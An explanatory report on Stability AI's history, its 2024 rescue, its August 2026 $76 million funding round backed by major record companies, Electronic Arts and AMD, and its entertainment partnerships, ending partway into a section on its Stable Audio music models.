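# Stability AI's August 2026 funding round and its entertainment-industry investors

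## What is Stability AI, and what happened to it before 2026?

On 25 August 2026 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, announced that it had raised $76 million from a group that included Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group, Warner Music Group and the games publisher Electronic Arts. The first three are the world's largest record companies, known as the three majors. All four are rights holders, meaning they own copyright in recordings, songs, images or games. Stability AI had been unable to pay its cloud-computing bills little more than two years earlier.

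Stability AI makes generative models, which are AI systems that learn from very many examples to produce new images, audio, video or text. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, started the company in London in 2019. Companies House, the British company register, lists its incorporation date as 4 November 2019. The company's early statements name Mostaque as the only founder, but *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) calls him a co-founder and mentions another, Cyrus Hodes, who later sued Mostaque and the company over the sale of Hodes's stake.

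### Stable Diffusion and the first $101 million

Few people had heard of Stability before August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of the startup Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the project, which drew on their earlier research. Stability's staff also contributed, and the company supplied the computing power for training, which took about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Sifted, which covers European startups, later described Stable Diffusion as a model that Stability "helped finance", which seems fair.

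Stable Diffusion stood out because of how it was released. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called "weights". OpenAI kept the weights of its rival image generator, DALL-E, on its own servers. Stability published Stable Diffusion's weights, a practice known as releasing open weights, so anyone could download the file and run it under a licence. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote a week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, "They released the whole thing." The model ran on a good consumer graphics card and, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, its licence allowed commercial use. By October, according to a company statement that month, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model, and over a million people had registered for DreamStudio, the company's own website for making images with it. But developers who had the file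 didn't need to pay Stability for anything, and the company spent the next two years looking for something to charge for.

The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned image links that a German non-profit had gathered from the public web. The images were unlicensed, because nobody had asked the rights holders for permission. Licensed data is training material that a developer has permission to use, through either a negotiated contract or a public licence such as Creative Commons. Stability's choice of unlicensed images led to copyright suits, some of which continued after the managers who made that choice had left.

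Young technology companies usually cover their early losses by selling equity, or shares, which give the buyer a claim on the company's value and sometimes a vote. In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors at about the same time, and the price per share implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. Small investors had valued Stability at $100 million in the summer of 2022. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), which draws on interviews with 20 investors, former employees and others, gives the fullest account of what came next. About ten days after the first test release of Stable Diffusion, a member of the investment team at Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque. Within another ten days Mostaque was telling people that he had an offer. Coatue agreed to invest $50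 million at a valuation of $500 million, and the venture capital firm Lightspeed joined as co-leader. When the round closed on 19 September, it had reached $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The median startup at that stage was valued at $12 million.

Stability AI announced the $101 million on 17 October 2022 without giving a valuation. The $1 billion valuation comes from press reports, and Silicon Canals, citing Bloomberg, describes it as "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. At that valuation, $101 million buys about a tenth of the company. Coatue's first money appears to have gone in at the lower price, so the new investors together probably held somewhat more than a tenth, and in any case far less than half. Their minority stake mattered a year later, when they tried to remove the founder.

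### The crisis of 2023 and early 2024

Stability used part of the new money to pay overdue bills from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company caught up on its payments only after Coatue and Lightspeed invested. In November 2022, Amazon (2022) announced that Stability had chosen AWS as its preferred cloud provider. By March 2023, Stability was seeking more money at a valuation of about $4 billion, Fortune (2023) reported, though Mostaque disputes that anyone held formal talks about a valuation. Several well-known funds met with the company, but none invested at close to that price.

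For 2023 Stability projected $11 million in revenue against $153 million in costs, according to Forbes figures repeated in the newsletter article *Instability at Stability AI*. The Decoder, a German AI news site, splits the costs into $99 million for computing, nine times the projected revenue, and $54 million for staff. OpenAI had Microsoft to cover such costs, and Anthropic had Amazon and later Google, but Stability had no backer of that size.

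Bergen and Metz (2023), in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, put Stability's spending at roughly $8 million a month in October 2023, compared with the nearly $13 million implied by the forecast. Unpaid bills may explain some of the gap. Data Center Dynamics, again relying on Forbes, reported that Stability had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million for August when it fell due. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Mostaque wrote in a since-deleted post that the company had made $1.2 million in revenue in August and was on course for $3 million in November. Even $3 million would have covered well under half of the lower estimate of monthly spending.

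In October 2023 the chipmaker Intel gave Stability emergency funding through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares at a later funding round. Intel was a strategic investor, meaning one that also does business with the company it backs. It had already named Stability the "anchor customer" for a new supercomputer. Two people told Bergen and Metz that the investment depended partly on Stability using Intel processors, but a Stability spokesperson said that none of the capital received so far was contingent on any specific hardware. Reports also differ on the amount. Bergen and Metz give just under $50 million, while The Decoder gives $20 million, mostly in computing power. Intel may have promised the larger amount and delivered only the smaller one, but neither report confirms this.

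By then the company's relations with its investors had broken down. Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, had told the company by the end of January 2023 that it should find a new chief executive, according to one of Mathews and Garfinkle's sources. Former employees described a business with no structure and a strategy that changed daily. Mostaque replied that a defined strategy would have been "weird" for such a company so early on, and admitted that he had chosen some senior staff badly. In June Forbes accused him of exaggerating his credentials and Stability's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed complained that recent financial figures did not match what it had heard earlier.

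The Intel deal then created a conflict of interest for Coatue, which held a large stake in Intel's rival AMD, and Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October. Later that month it wrote to Stability's management to demand that Mostaque resign and that the company open talks on a sale. Coatue could not force either, because Mostaque held a majority of the votes and, by his account, the company had no mechanism for removing him. Stability sounded out potential buyers that autumn, including the AI companies Cohere and Jasper, but no sale followed.

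Several senior people left in 2023 and 2024. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team, resigned in 2023 because he objected to the company's approach to copyright. Rombach, who had co-led work on Stable Diffusion, left in March 2024. On 22 March the company announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board, and that the chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and the chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, would run it together in the interim. Mostaque presented the decision as his own and said he wanted to work on decentralised AI. According to The Decoder's summary, Forbes reported that he left only after the company's backers had united against him.

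Layoffs followed in April. Sifted's source said that most of the British staff would lose their jobs, while UKTN's *AI startup Stability lays off 10% of staff* (2024) reports that the company laid off around 20 people, a tenth of its workforce. Both may describe the same layoffs, since the British company had only 45 employees in 2023. According to reporting by The Information, cited in The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*, Stability took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024, and it owed cloud providers nearly $100 million.

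### The June 2024 rescue

On 25 June 2024 Stability AI announced a "significant" new investment without naming a sum. The Wall Street Journal reported $80 million, and a person familiar with the financing gave Bloomberg about the same figure (Bloomberg Law, *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds*, 2024). The investors included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president and a co-founder of the music file-sharing service Napster; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and the venture capital firm Greycroft. Coatue and Lightspeed also put in more money, now that Mostaque had left.

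Eighty million dollars would not have paid off what the company already owed, so the rescue depended on creditors giving up their claims. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says Stability's suppliers forgave more than $100 million in debt and released the company from $300 million in future spending obligations. Complete Music Update (2024), drawing on separate reporting by The Information, also attributes the debt relief to "cloud providers and other suppliers". National Technology News' *UK generative AI firm Stability AI ‘raises $80m’ in funding* instead says Stability's "founders" forgave $100 million. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the company owed cloud providers alone nearly $100 million and no other report has the founders lending it money on that scale. None of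 these reports breaks the sum down by supplier.

Stability had committed to spend the $300 million in later years. The sum was more than 25 times the revenue it had projected for 2023. Prem Akkaraju, who negotiated for the new investors, said afterwards that everyone at the table thought the company "too important to the ecosystem to fail". The suppliers had a simpler reason to settle, since creditors would have recovered very little from a bankruptcy. Endole's *Stability AI*, a digest of the British company's filed accounts, lists total assets of £12.3 million at the end of 2023, including £3.3 million in cash.

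The deal was less generous to the earlier shareholders. When a company in trouble issues many new shares at a low price, its existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company. If a company with 100 shares issues another 100, someone who held ten of them goes from owning a tenth of the company to a twentieth. The Information expected the new money to shrink some existing stakes in this way and possibly to lower the valuation, which nobody made public. Control also changed hands. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024), a notice from the two men's law firm, refers to "new leadership and control". Akkaraju became chief executive and Parker executive chairman, and Greycroft and Coatue each took a board seat.

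Akkaraju had run Weta Digital, the visual-effects company that worked on the *Avatar* films, and James Cameron, who directed them, joined Stability's board within months. In December 2024 Akkaraju told a conference that the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" and that business was growing by triple digits, but he would not disclose revenue (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). The accounts the British company filed a year later support his claim of growth. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd* lists turnover of £43.9 million for 2024, several times the $11 million projected for the year before.

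Akkaraju's remark about debt is harder to reconcile with the same accounts. They show total liabilities of £65.2 million at the end of 2024, £9.3 million more than a year earlier, even though suppliers had written off so much in between. Liabilities include more than borrowing from outsiders, however. The new investors' money may have reached the British company as a loan from an American parent, in which case Akkaraju's statement could still be true of the group as a whole. This is a guess, because Endole gives only the total.

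### From London to Los Angeles

The American parent, Stability AI, Inc., replaced Mostaque as the British company's registered controlling owner on 28 October 2024, four months after the rescue. The move to the United States had begun earlier. Stability issued its 2022 funding announcement from London and San Francisco, and its June 2024 one from Los Angeles. By August 2026 it had closed its London office and was working from Los Angeles, according to Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing*. The British company still exists as a legal entity, and early in 2026 it had a registered address in Notting Hill.

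Stability's target customers changed more slowly. Before the rescue, The Information had suggested that Parker and Akkaraju could bring the company closer to media and entertainment companies that might buy its software. But in June 2024 the new management was still targeting four markets: services for developers, custom models for large businesses, production tools for creators ranging from independents to major studios, and consumer apps. Parker also promised to keep releasing open models. Two years later the company described itself as a maker of AI products for professional creatives in music, gaming and entertainment, which TNW's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* calls a narrower brief than its earlier one. Many customers in that market own large catalogues of copyrighted work, so a company that hopes to sell to them has a commercial reason to train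 on licensed data, apart from any lawsuit.

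## Who invested in August 2026, and what do the announced figures mean?

Four owners of large copyrighted catalogues became Stability AI shareholders in August 2026. The company said it raised $76 million in "new capital" and called the round a Series B, a label young private companies usually give to their second named share sale. Stability had already sold shares for $101 million in 2022, before its 2024 rescue, so the label makes most sense if the company is counting from when the new management took over. It adds up its total funding the same way.

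### The investors

The release names eleven participants, of whom six were buying shares for the first time and five had invested before. It also lists ten earlier backers but does not indicate that any of them invested again.

| | Companies and funds | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| New investors | Electronic Arts, Sony Music Group, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group, AMD Ventures, Pacific Alliance Ventures | None |
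| Earlier investors that invested again | Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital | Sean Parker, Eric Schmidt |
| Earlier investors not named as taking part | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Mantis Capital, Sound Ventures, WPP | Prem Akkaraju, Mark Burnett, James Cameron, Kevin Mayer, Robert Nelsen, Patrick Whitesell |

Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner are new shareholders in Stability, but they were already working with the company, which calls them existing strategic partners. TNW points out that Sony Music, unlike them, had announced no comparable partnership.

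Electronic Arts publishes *The Sims* and the *EA Sports FC* football games. According to TNW, a Saudi-led consortium took it private three weeks before the announcement, in the largest leveraged buyout ever completed. In a leveraged buyout, the buyers borrow much of the price, and the company they buy usually carries the debt. Electronic Arts was therefore heavily indebted when Stability announced it as an investor.

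AMD Ventures is the investment arm of AMD, the Intel rival whose shares had put Coatue in a conflict of interest in 2023. AMD is now an investor in Stability, and the release doesn't mention Intel. That doesn't prove that Intel has sold its holding or lost its claim. The release also omits O'Shaughnessy Ventures, which took part in the 2024 rescue and whose founder, Jim O'Shaughnessy, was Stability's chairman until then. The company profile at the end of the Stability AI newswire text leaves out Kadmos Capital and Pacific Alliance Ventures, though both appear earlier in the same document. These lists contain the names the company wanted to mention and are not a register of shareholders.

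Coatue invested in Stability in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and tried to force out the founder in between. Stability says Kadmos Capital is investing for a second consecutive round, but did not name it in the June 2024 announcement. Stability called that an "initial round", so Kadmos probably invested later, while the company was still taking money on the same terms.

The earlier backers not named as taking part come largely from entertainment and advertising. WPP is the advertising group that owns the agency Ogilvy, and Sound Ventures is the firm of the actor Ashton Kutcher and the music manager Guy Oseary. Burnett produced the television series *Survivor*, Mayer ran Disney's streaming business and Whitesell is a Hollywood talent agent. Nelsen, by contrast, is a venture capitalist best known for backing biotechnology companies. The most notable absence is Lightspeed, which co-led the 2022 round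 and invested again in 2024. Its absence might reflect doubts about the company, or only the limits of the fund that made the first investment.

Some press reports list different investors. TechCentral.ie's *Sony, Universal and Warner invest in Stability AI* lists WPP as an investor in this round, and Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors* includes Cameron among the existing investors who joined it. The release supports neither claim. It names the five earlier backers who invested again, and WPP and Cameron are not among them.

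Stability said the round included investments from its existing strategic partners Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner. Its next sentence praised WPP as a partner and investor "throughout" the company's growth under the new leadership, so it is easy to mistake WPP for a fourth partner in the round. "Throughout" also overstates how long WPP had been an investor, since Stability AI (2025) announced WPP's investment on 5 March 2025, more than eight months after Akkaraju took over.

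### Uses of the money and the board

Stability said it would spend the money on its products for creative production, applied research and its professional services arm. Professional services usually means paid custom work for clients, such as adapting a model to a studio's own material. The company did not say how it would divide the $76 million, or how much it would spend on computing, its largest cost in 2023. Akkaraju said that, besides money, the investors brought "expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists".

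Coatue co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board at the same time. The other members are Akkaraju, Parker as executive chairman, Cameron, and Dana Settle, the co-founder and managing partner of Greycroft. In June 2024, Coatue's representative was Colin Bryant, its chief operating officer. Bryant is not on the 2026 list, so Laffont appears to have replaced him, and Coatue's influence on the board probably hasn't changed.

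All five directors either invested in Stability themselves or represent a fund that did. None comes from a record company or Electronic Arts. Investors without a board seat sometimes negotiate the right to send an observer, who attends board meetings but cannot vote, or to receive regular financial reports. Stability has not said whether any of the new shareholders negotiated either right.

### What the $232 million includes

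The release's headline also gives a larger figure of $232 million in total funding "under new leadership". This covers two equity rounds and some convertible notes since Akkaraju's appointment in June 2024, and excludes the $101 million raised in 2022 and the Intel note of 2023. TNW's opening summary omits the qualification and calls $232 million the company's total funding, although the article includes it further down. Adding the 2022 and 2023 sums gives a lifetime total of roughly $350 million to $380 million, depending on which report of Intel's contribution is right. That total excludes whatever the small investors paid before the summer of 2022.

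If $76 million of the $232 million came from the new round, Stability had already raised the other $156 million since June 2024. The company has not broken down the $156 million. If the 2024 equity round came to $80 million, as SiliconANGLE and others reported, the other $76 million came from convertible notes and anything else the company counted. This remainder is an inference, and it matches the size of the new round only by coincidence.

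The $80 million is the weakest part of the calculation because Stability never confirmed an amount for 2024 and other reports complicate the figure. In its report on the WPP deal, the private-capital news site BeBeez cited earlier reports that Stability had raised $50 million by July 2024 and was seeking another $30 million. Tech.eu's *Ad giant WPP invests in Stability AI* (2025) cited sources who said WPP's undisclosed investment was part of an extension to the $80 million round.

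These accounts are consistent if $80 million was the target, the company had received $50 million by the summer of 2024, and WPP and others supplied the rest later. The estimate of $76 million for notes would then still hold. If WPP's money was in addition to the full $80 million, the notes totaled less. If the company never received much more than $50 million of the $80 million, the notes could have totaled about $100 million.

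The notes probably date from after 2024. Unconverted notes count as debt, and Fortune (2024) quoted Akkaraju in December 2024 as saying the company had no debt. He may have been speaking loosely, or some notes may already have converted by then. The simpler explanation is that investors lent Stability the money between early 2025 and the summer of 2026 to fund it between share sales. Companies often use convertible notes for this because the two sides can put off agreeing on a valuation.

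Nobody has said who lent the money. Seven backers named in the August 2026 release were not in the June 2024 announcement: Kadmos Capital, Mantis Capital, WPP, Burnett, Cameron, Mayer and Whitesell. Each must have bought shares in the extended 2024 round, lent money through a note or acquired a stake from an earlier shareholder. WPP invested in the extended round if Tech.eu's sources are right, and Kadmos probably did too, given Stability's remark about consecutive rounds. The public record does not indicate how the other five invested.

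### The valuation, the stakes and the lead investor

Stability gave no valuation for the August 2026 round and did not say how much each investor contributed. It also named no lead investor, the investor who negotiates the price and terms and usually contributes the most. *MoFo Advises Stability AI on $76 Million Series B Funding Round*, a notice from Stability's law firm, Morrison Foerster, repeats the amount and the names of the new investors and adds only the names of the lawyers.

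TechCentral.ie reported that the three major record companies were leading the round, but the release doesn't support this. Lead investors often take a board seat, which would make Coatue a likelier lead than any record company. But Coatue already had a seat, so Laffont joining the board is only weak evidence that it led the round.

Without a valuation, outsiders cannot tell how much of the company the investors bought. The calculation itself is simple:

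share of the company bought = new money ÷ post-money valuation

If the round valued Stability at $500 million including the new cash, investors got 15.2% of the company for their $76 million. At $1 billion, they got 7.6%. Both valuations are examples taken from 2022, when Coatue alone agreed to the lower one and the whole group of investors then agreed to the higher one. The 2026 valuation could be between them or well outside that range.

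Both percentages cover all eleven participants together. The participants almost certainly paid different amounts, but if each had paid the same, about $6.9 million, the three major record companies would jointly own 4.1% of the company at the lower valuation and 2.1% at the higher one. The record companies are small shareholders unless they supplied most of the money at a low valuation. Even combined, the shares all eleven participants bought in this round would fall far short of a majority.

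Earlier investors who did not take part in the round now own a smaller share of the company, presumably including Lightspeed, WPP and Cameron. An investor who held 10% before the round and bought nothing would hold 8.5% after it at a $500 million valuation, or 9.2% at a $1 billion valuation.

Any notes that have yet to convert would change the percentages again. Suppose noteholders are owed $76 million, as the subtraction suggests, and convert at the price the new investors paid. In the $500 million example, the conversion would create another $76 million of shares, bringing the total value of the company's shares at that price to $576 million and reducing the new investors' stake from 15.2% to 13.2%. Noteholders usually get a discount as a reward for lending early. With a 20% discount, their $76 million would buy shares worth $95 million, leaving the new investors with 12.8%.

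Experienced investors anticipate this and often insist on a valuation that treats the notes as already converted, in which case they keep the full 15.2% and the older shareholders bear all the dilution. Stability has not disclosed which method it used or whether the notes converted as part of the round.

An investor's percentage stake is also a poor guide to its rights, which depend on share terms that are not public. Investors in a round like this one commonly receive preferred shares, which let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company cheaply. Because Stability came close to insolvency in 2024, that right could be worth more than an extra percentage point of ownership. Preferred shares can also carry a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. A record company with 1% and a veto would have more influence over Stability's future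 than one with 3% and no special rights.

The investors' accounts might eventually show some of the amounts, but companies don't normally itemise investments this small relative to their size. Warner's annual filing for the 12 months to 30 September 2026 covers the date of the announcement. Boles (2026), in *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026*, gives Warner's revenue for that year as $7.437 billion. Even the entire round would have cost Warner only about 1% of that revenue, or less than four weeks of its estimated income from YouTube, and Warner's actual share was smaller because ten other investors took part. Electronic Arts is even less likely to disclose a figure because it is no longer publicly traded.

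### Was this the first AI company with all three majors as investors?

Paine wrote in *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding with all three majors*, a report for the trade magazine Music Week, that Stability is "believed to be" the first AI company to receive "direct equity investment" from all three major music companies "in a funding round". Interspace Music states this as fact. Stability did not make the claim in its release, although it would have had good reason to advertise it. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* reports that all three now hold equity but does not call this a first.

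Klay Vision, a music-generation company in Los Angeles, was the first AI company to sign licensing agreements with all three major record labels, according to *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*. This doesn't contradict Paine's statement, because Klay's agreements are for licences, not equity.

The claim also covers only "direct" investments made "in a funding round". It excludes stakes held through an outside investment fund and shares that a record company receives as part of a licensing deal or a legal settlement. Another AI company could have all three majors as shareholders by one of those routes without contradicting the claim. Private companies rarely publish their shareholder lists, so an earlier case could also have gone unnoticed. No counterexample has come to light and the statement is probably true, but Paine's cautious wording is better supported than Interspace Music's.

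## What had the entertainment companies already agreed with Stability?

Four companies announced partnerships with Stability in 2025: WPP in March, Electronic Arts (EA) and Universal in October, and Warner in November. The announcements describe AI tools for the partners' staff, clients or artists. No partner says in the announcements that Stability may train models on its catalogue, although some press reports describe the deals as allowing this. The contracts are private, so a partner may have granted more than it announced.

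### WPP

According to WPP (2025), its agencies planned to use Stability's image, video, 3D and audio models in client campaigns and to build the models into WPP Open, the group's own AI software. The companies also agreed to do joint research. WPP would tell Stability what agencies need in practice, and Stability would use this to improve its products.

One aim was concept testing, in which an agency shows a client a generated picture of an idea before anyone pays for a film crew. If the client dislikes the idea, the agency can drop it cheaply. WPP also hoped that closer contact with Stability's staff would strengthen its own studios.

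WPP did not disclose what it would pay for the models or whether it would get anything its competitors could not. It said it spent £300 million a year on AI and technology through WPP Open, so Stability was probably one of many suppliers. The announcement does not cover what Stability's existing models were trained on, or whether new ones could be trained on WPP's campaigns. Clients often own the advertisements they commission, so WPP may have had little to license. The announcement also does not mention consent or pay for the photographers, illustrators and performers whose work goes into advertising.

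### Electronic Arts

On 23 October 2025, EA (2025) announced that it would develop AI models and tools with Stability for its own artists, designers and developers. Of the four partners, EA described its aims most clearly.

The first project aims to build tools that generate textures, the flat images wrapped around 3D shapes in a game. In physically based rendering, a set of textures records a material's properties, such as its colour and roughness, and the game uses them to calculate how light bounces off it. EA wants the textures' colour and response to light to stay accurate in any setting, and its examples are a football jersey under stadium floodlights and a coffee table in soft morning light. An ordinary image generator is little help because it draws highlights and shadows into the picture, and these look wrong as soon as the light in the game moves.

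The companies are also exploring a system that previews a 3D environment from a series of prompts. A designer could compare several versions of a street or stadium before anyone builds one in detail. EA presented this mainly as a way to make prototypes, but it also wrote about artists directing "the generation of game content", which could include scenes that players eventually see. EA already has a tool, HeadStart, that turns photographs into likenesses of real people for its games, and it hopes to make all its other 3D content at a similar speed.

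Stability AI agreed to place its 3D researchers directly with EA's teams. It cited its ranking on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as evidence of its expertise: three of its models were among the ten most-liked for turning images into 3D objects. Likes measure popularity with developers, so a large games studio would need more evidence of the models' quality.

EA did not say whether its artists' existing work would be used to train models, or whether staff could decline to use the tools. Artists' consent works differently here than in music because employers usually own what their staff make at work, so EA may be able to train a model on its artists' textures without asking or paying them separately.

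#### The reaction to the deal

Steve Kestell, head of technical art for EA Sports, called the planned tools "smarter paintbrushes". EA wrote that AI "can't imagine, empathize, or dream" and that its staff would continue to do those things.

Parts of the games press were unconvinced. PC Gamer's *Electronic Arts signs a deal with Stability AI* introduced EA's long description of the partnership with the words "deep breath" and kept "empowering" in quotation marks. ScreenHub's *EA announces partnership with Stability AI to ’empower’ developers* questioned whether the tools would save time, citing research in which developers who used AI worked 19% more slowly. That research is probably a 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR, which timed experienced programmers using tools from early that year. The trial is weak evidence about how fast an artist can make textures with a tool designed for the job,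 and AI models have improved a great deal since.

EA promised its staff more time for "what matters most", meaning building games. If the tools do reduce the hours needed for each texture, a studio could make more textures with the same team or the same number with a smaller one. EA made no commitment about jobs in the announcement.

#### The buyout

EA's change of ownership makes that question more pressing. Shortly before announcing the partnership, EA agreed to go private in a deal worth $55 billion, including debt, according to ETCentric's *EA and Stability AI Partner to Develop Models, Creative Tools* (2025). The buyers were Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the private equity firm Silver Lake and Jared Kushner's investment firm, Affinity Partners. They completed the purchase in early August 2026.

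At 8%, for example, every $10 billion of debt from the buyout would cost EA $800 million a year in interest. The new owners therefore have a strong reason to want games that cost less to make, or more games for the same budget. Faster texture work and prototyping could help with both, but they affect only part of a game's cost, and EA has published no estimate of the savings it expects.

The debt is probably not the main reason for the partnership. EA had used machine learning for years, including in animation and physics simulation, and it signed with Stability about nine months before the new owners took over, though it knew then that the buyout was coming. The debt is more likely to affect how quickly EA adopts the tools and whether it spends the savings on larger games or on interest.

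### Universal and Warner

Universal's agreement with Stability began as a research project. In their joint announcement of 30 October 2025, Universal and Stability AI (2025) said that Stability's researchers and product teams would work with Universal's artists to learn what they need from AI tools and how they respond to using them. Together they would explore new ways to record and compose. The companies did not name a product or give a release date.

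Warner followed on 19 November. It and Stability promised "professional-grade tools", using "ethically trained models", to help artists, songwriters and producers experiment, compose and produce (Stability AI, 2025). Stability would again study how artists use the technology, and the companies again named no product or date.

Both announcements concern professional musicians. Ten months later, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, listed Stability with Spotify, Udio and Klay as partners that would launch AI services on which fans "remix and interact with music they know and love", according to a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Kyncl may have been grouping the partners loosely, but if he meant it literally, Warner's plans with Stability have grown. A tool for composing new music can work without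 any Warner recordings. To let fans remix famous songs, Stability would need a kind of licence that neither company mentioned in 2025.

#### Consent and pay

Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said the company would consider only AI tools based on models "trained responsibly". Universal also committed in general terms to AI products that attribute work accurately and help "compensate artists". Warner promised to protect creators' rights and open "new pathways for revenue".

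Neither company explained how artists could agree to or refuse the use of their recordings, or said how much they would be paid. It isn't clear what the payments would be for. Artists might receive a fee when a model trains on their recordings, or a share of what customers pay for the tools. "New pathways for revenue" could also mean only that musicians will earn money from music they make with Stability's software, in which case Stability would owe them nothing. Record companies often own the recordings their artists make, so some artists might have no contractual right to refuse. Songwriters and music publishers hold separate rights in the songs themselves, and a full training licence would have to cover those too.

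### Did any partner license its catalogue for training?

The Universal announcement refers to "fully licensed" tools, which does not necessarily mean that Universal had supplied the licence. A developer can train a fully licensed model without any Universal recordings, for instance by licensing a library of background music. In the same announcement, Stability described its existing Stable Audio models as "trained exclusively on licensed data", and those models cannot have depended on a partnership that the companies were only then announcing.

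Universal announced an agreement with the music generator Udio in the same week as its Stability deal. Universal Music Group (2025) explicitly mentioned "new license agreements for recorded music and publishing" with Udio and the revenue they would bring. The law firm Manatt notes in *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* that Universal's artists and songwriters can expect income from the Udio licences. Universal had an extra reason to publicise those licences, because the agreement also settled its lawsuit against Udio. Still, if it had licensed its catalogue to Stability at the same time, it would probably have announced that too.

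TNW wrote that EA had signed a deal "to build models on its catalogue and intellectual property". Neither company said this in its account of the partnership, and TNW does not give a source. The claim may be right, since a model trained on EA's own textures would match the look of its games better than a general one.

The other report matters more to the music business. According to 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026), Universal, Sony and Warner licensed their catalogues for training as part of the August investment. If so, Stability would have gained access to much of the world's best-known recorded music. But Stability mentioned no such licences when it announced the round, although they would have impressed customers more than the investment.

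The article may also be wrong about when Stability released its audio models. Its author, Jordan Servan, writes that the company has released three new ones since the August round, but if he means the Stable Audio 3.0 family, Stability released it in May. The article may draw on The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music*, a profile from around the same time. The claim about the licences would carry more weight if it came from Parker, who would know as executive chairman. Without a named source or confirmation from a record company, it is better to treat the licences as unconfirmed.

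### Sony Music and AMD

Sony Music had announced no partnership with Stability AI when it invested, and none had become public by early December 2026. In August, Stability said that EA, Universal, Warner, WPP "and others" had chosen it as a strategic partner. Sony could be among the others, but Stability had good reason to name a third major record company if it could. Sony may have invested without a commercial agreement, or the two companies may have signed one and kept it private.

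AMD, whose venture arm also joined the round, had been working with Stability for about two years. They announced a partnership in 2024 at Computex, a computer trade show in Taiwan, according to TweakTown's *AMD opens the door to local Stable Diffusion AI image generation*. They adapted Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, one of Stability's image models, to run on the AI processor in AMD's newer laptop chips, so users can generate images without a separate graphics card or an internet service. Tom's Hardware reports that users run the model in a program called Amuse, under a Stability licence that is free for individuals and small businesses.

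In April 2025, AMD and Stability released faster versions of four other Stable Diffusion models for AMD's graphics cards and laptop chips, as Investing.com's *AMD Radeon and Ryzen AI APUs optimized for Stable Diffusion models* (2025) reports. Two of them generated images up to 3.8 times as fast as the standard versions, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Now Optimized for AMD Radeon™ GPUs and Ryzen™ AI APUs*. This figure compares two versions of the same models, so it doesn't show how AMD's chips perform against those of its larger rival, Nvidia.

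AMD has an interest in Stability because many people use Stable Diffusion on their own computers and are more likely to buy AMD chips if the models run well on them. AMD doesn't need a music or film catalogue for that, and it would benefit even if Stability's entertainment products failed.

### Joint products by December 2026

The adapted Stable Diffusion models are the only results of these partnerships that the public can download. By early December 2026 Stability had released no product developed jointly with EA, Universal or Warner, and none of the companies had published results from testing one.

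Stability released music software in 2026, including Stable Audio 3.0 and a plugin for using it in a digital audio workstation, the program in which musicians record and edit. In August, it presented both as its own products and credited neither record company. Artists from Universal or Warner may have influenced the design, since the purpose of the 2025 agreements was to gather their opinions, but neither label has described such a contribution. In a September note, Kyncl also referred to Stability's service for fans as still to come.

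Progress at EA and WPP is harder to judge from outside because both wanted tools mainly for their own staff. EA could be using a texture generator every day without announcing it. WPP had the simplest task, connecting existing models to software it already had, and may have finished long ago. Neither has published figures on the time or money saved.

EA, Universal and Warner had each been Stability's partner for at least nine months when they bought shares. They could have seen prototypes and internal test results in that time, so they may have had evidence to support investing even without a public product.

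## How do Stability's music models work, and what were they trained on?

Stability's own music models are easy to examine, unlike its joint projects with record companies. Stable Audio 3.0, released in May 2026, is a family of four models that generate instrumental music and sound effects from a written description. The paper *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers built, trained and tested them.

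The first Stable Audio, released in September 2023, made clips of up to 90 seconds. Stable Audio 2.0 followed in April 2024 and made tracks of up to three minutes. A few months later Stability released Stable Audio Open, which anyone could download but which made clips of only up to 47 seconds. *Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights* notes that Stability used a commercial dataset for version 2.0 and free public audio databases for the open model. Stable Audio 3.0 was trained on both kinds of data and makes tracks of more than six minutes. Three of its four models have open weights.

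### Compressing the sound

All of these versions use latent diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a compressed representation of audio, then decodes it into sound. The amount of compression determines how long a piece the model can practically generate.

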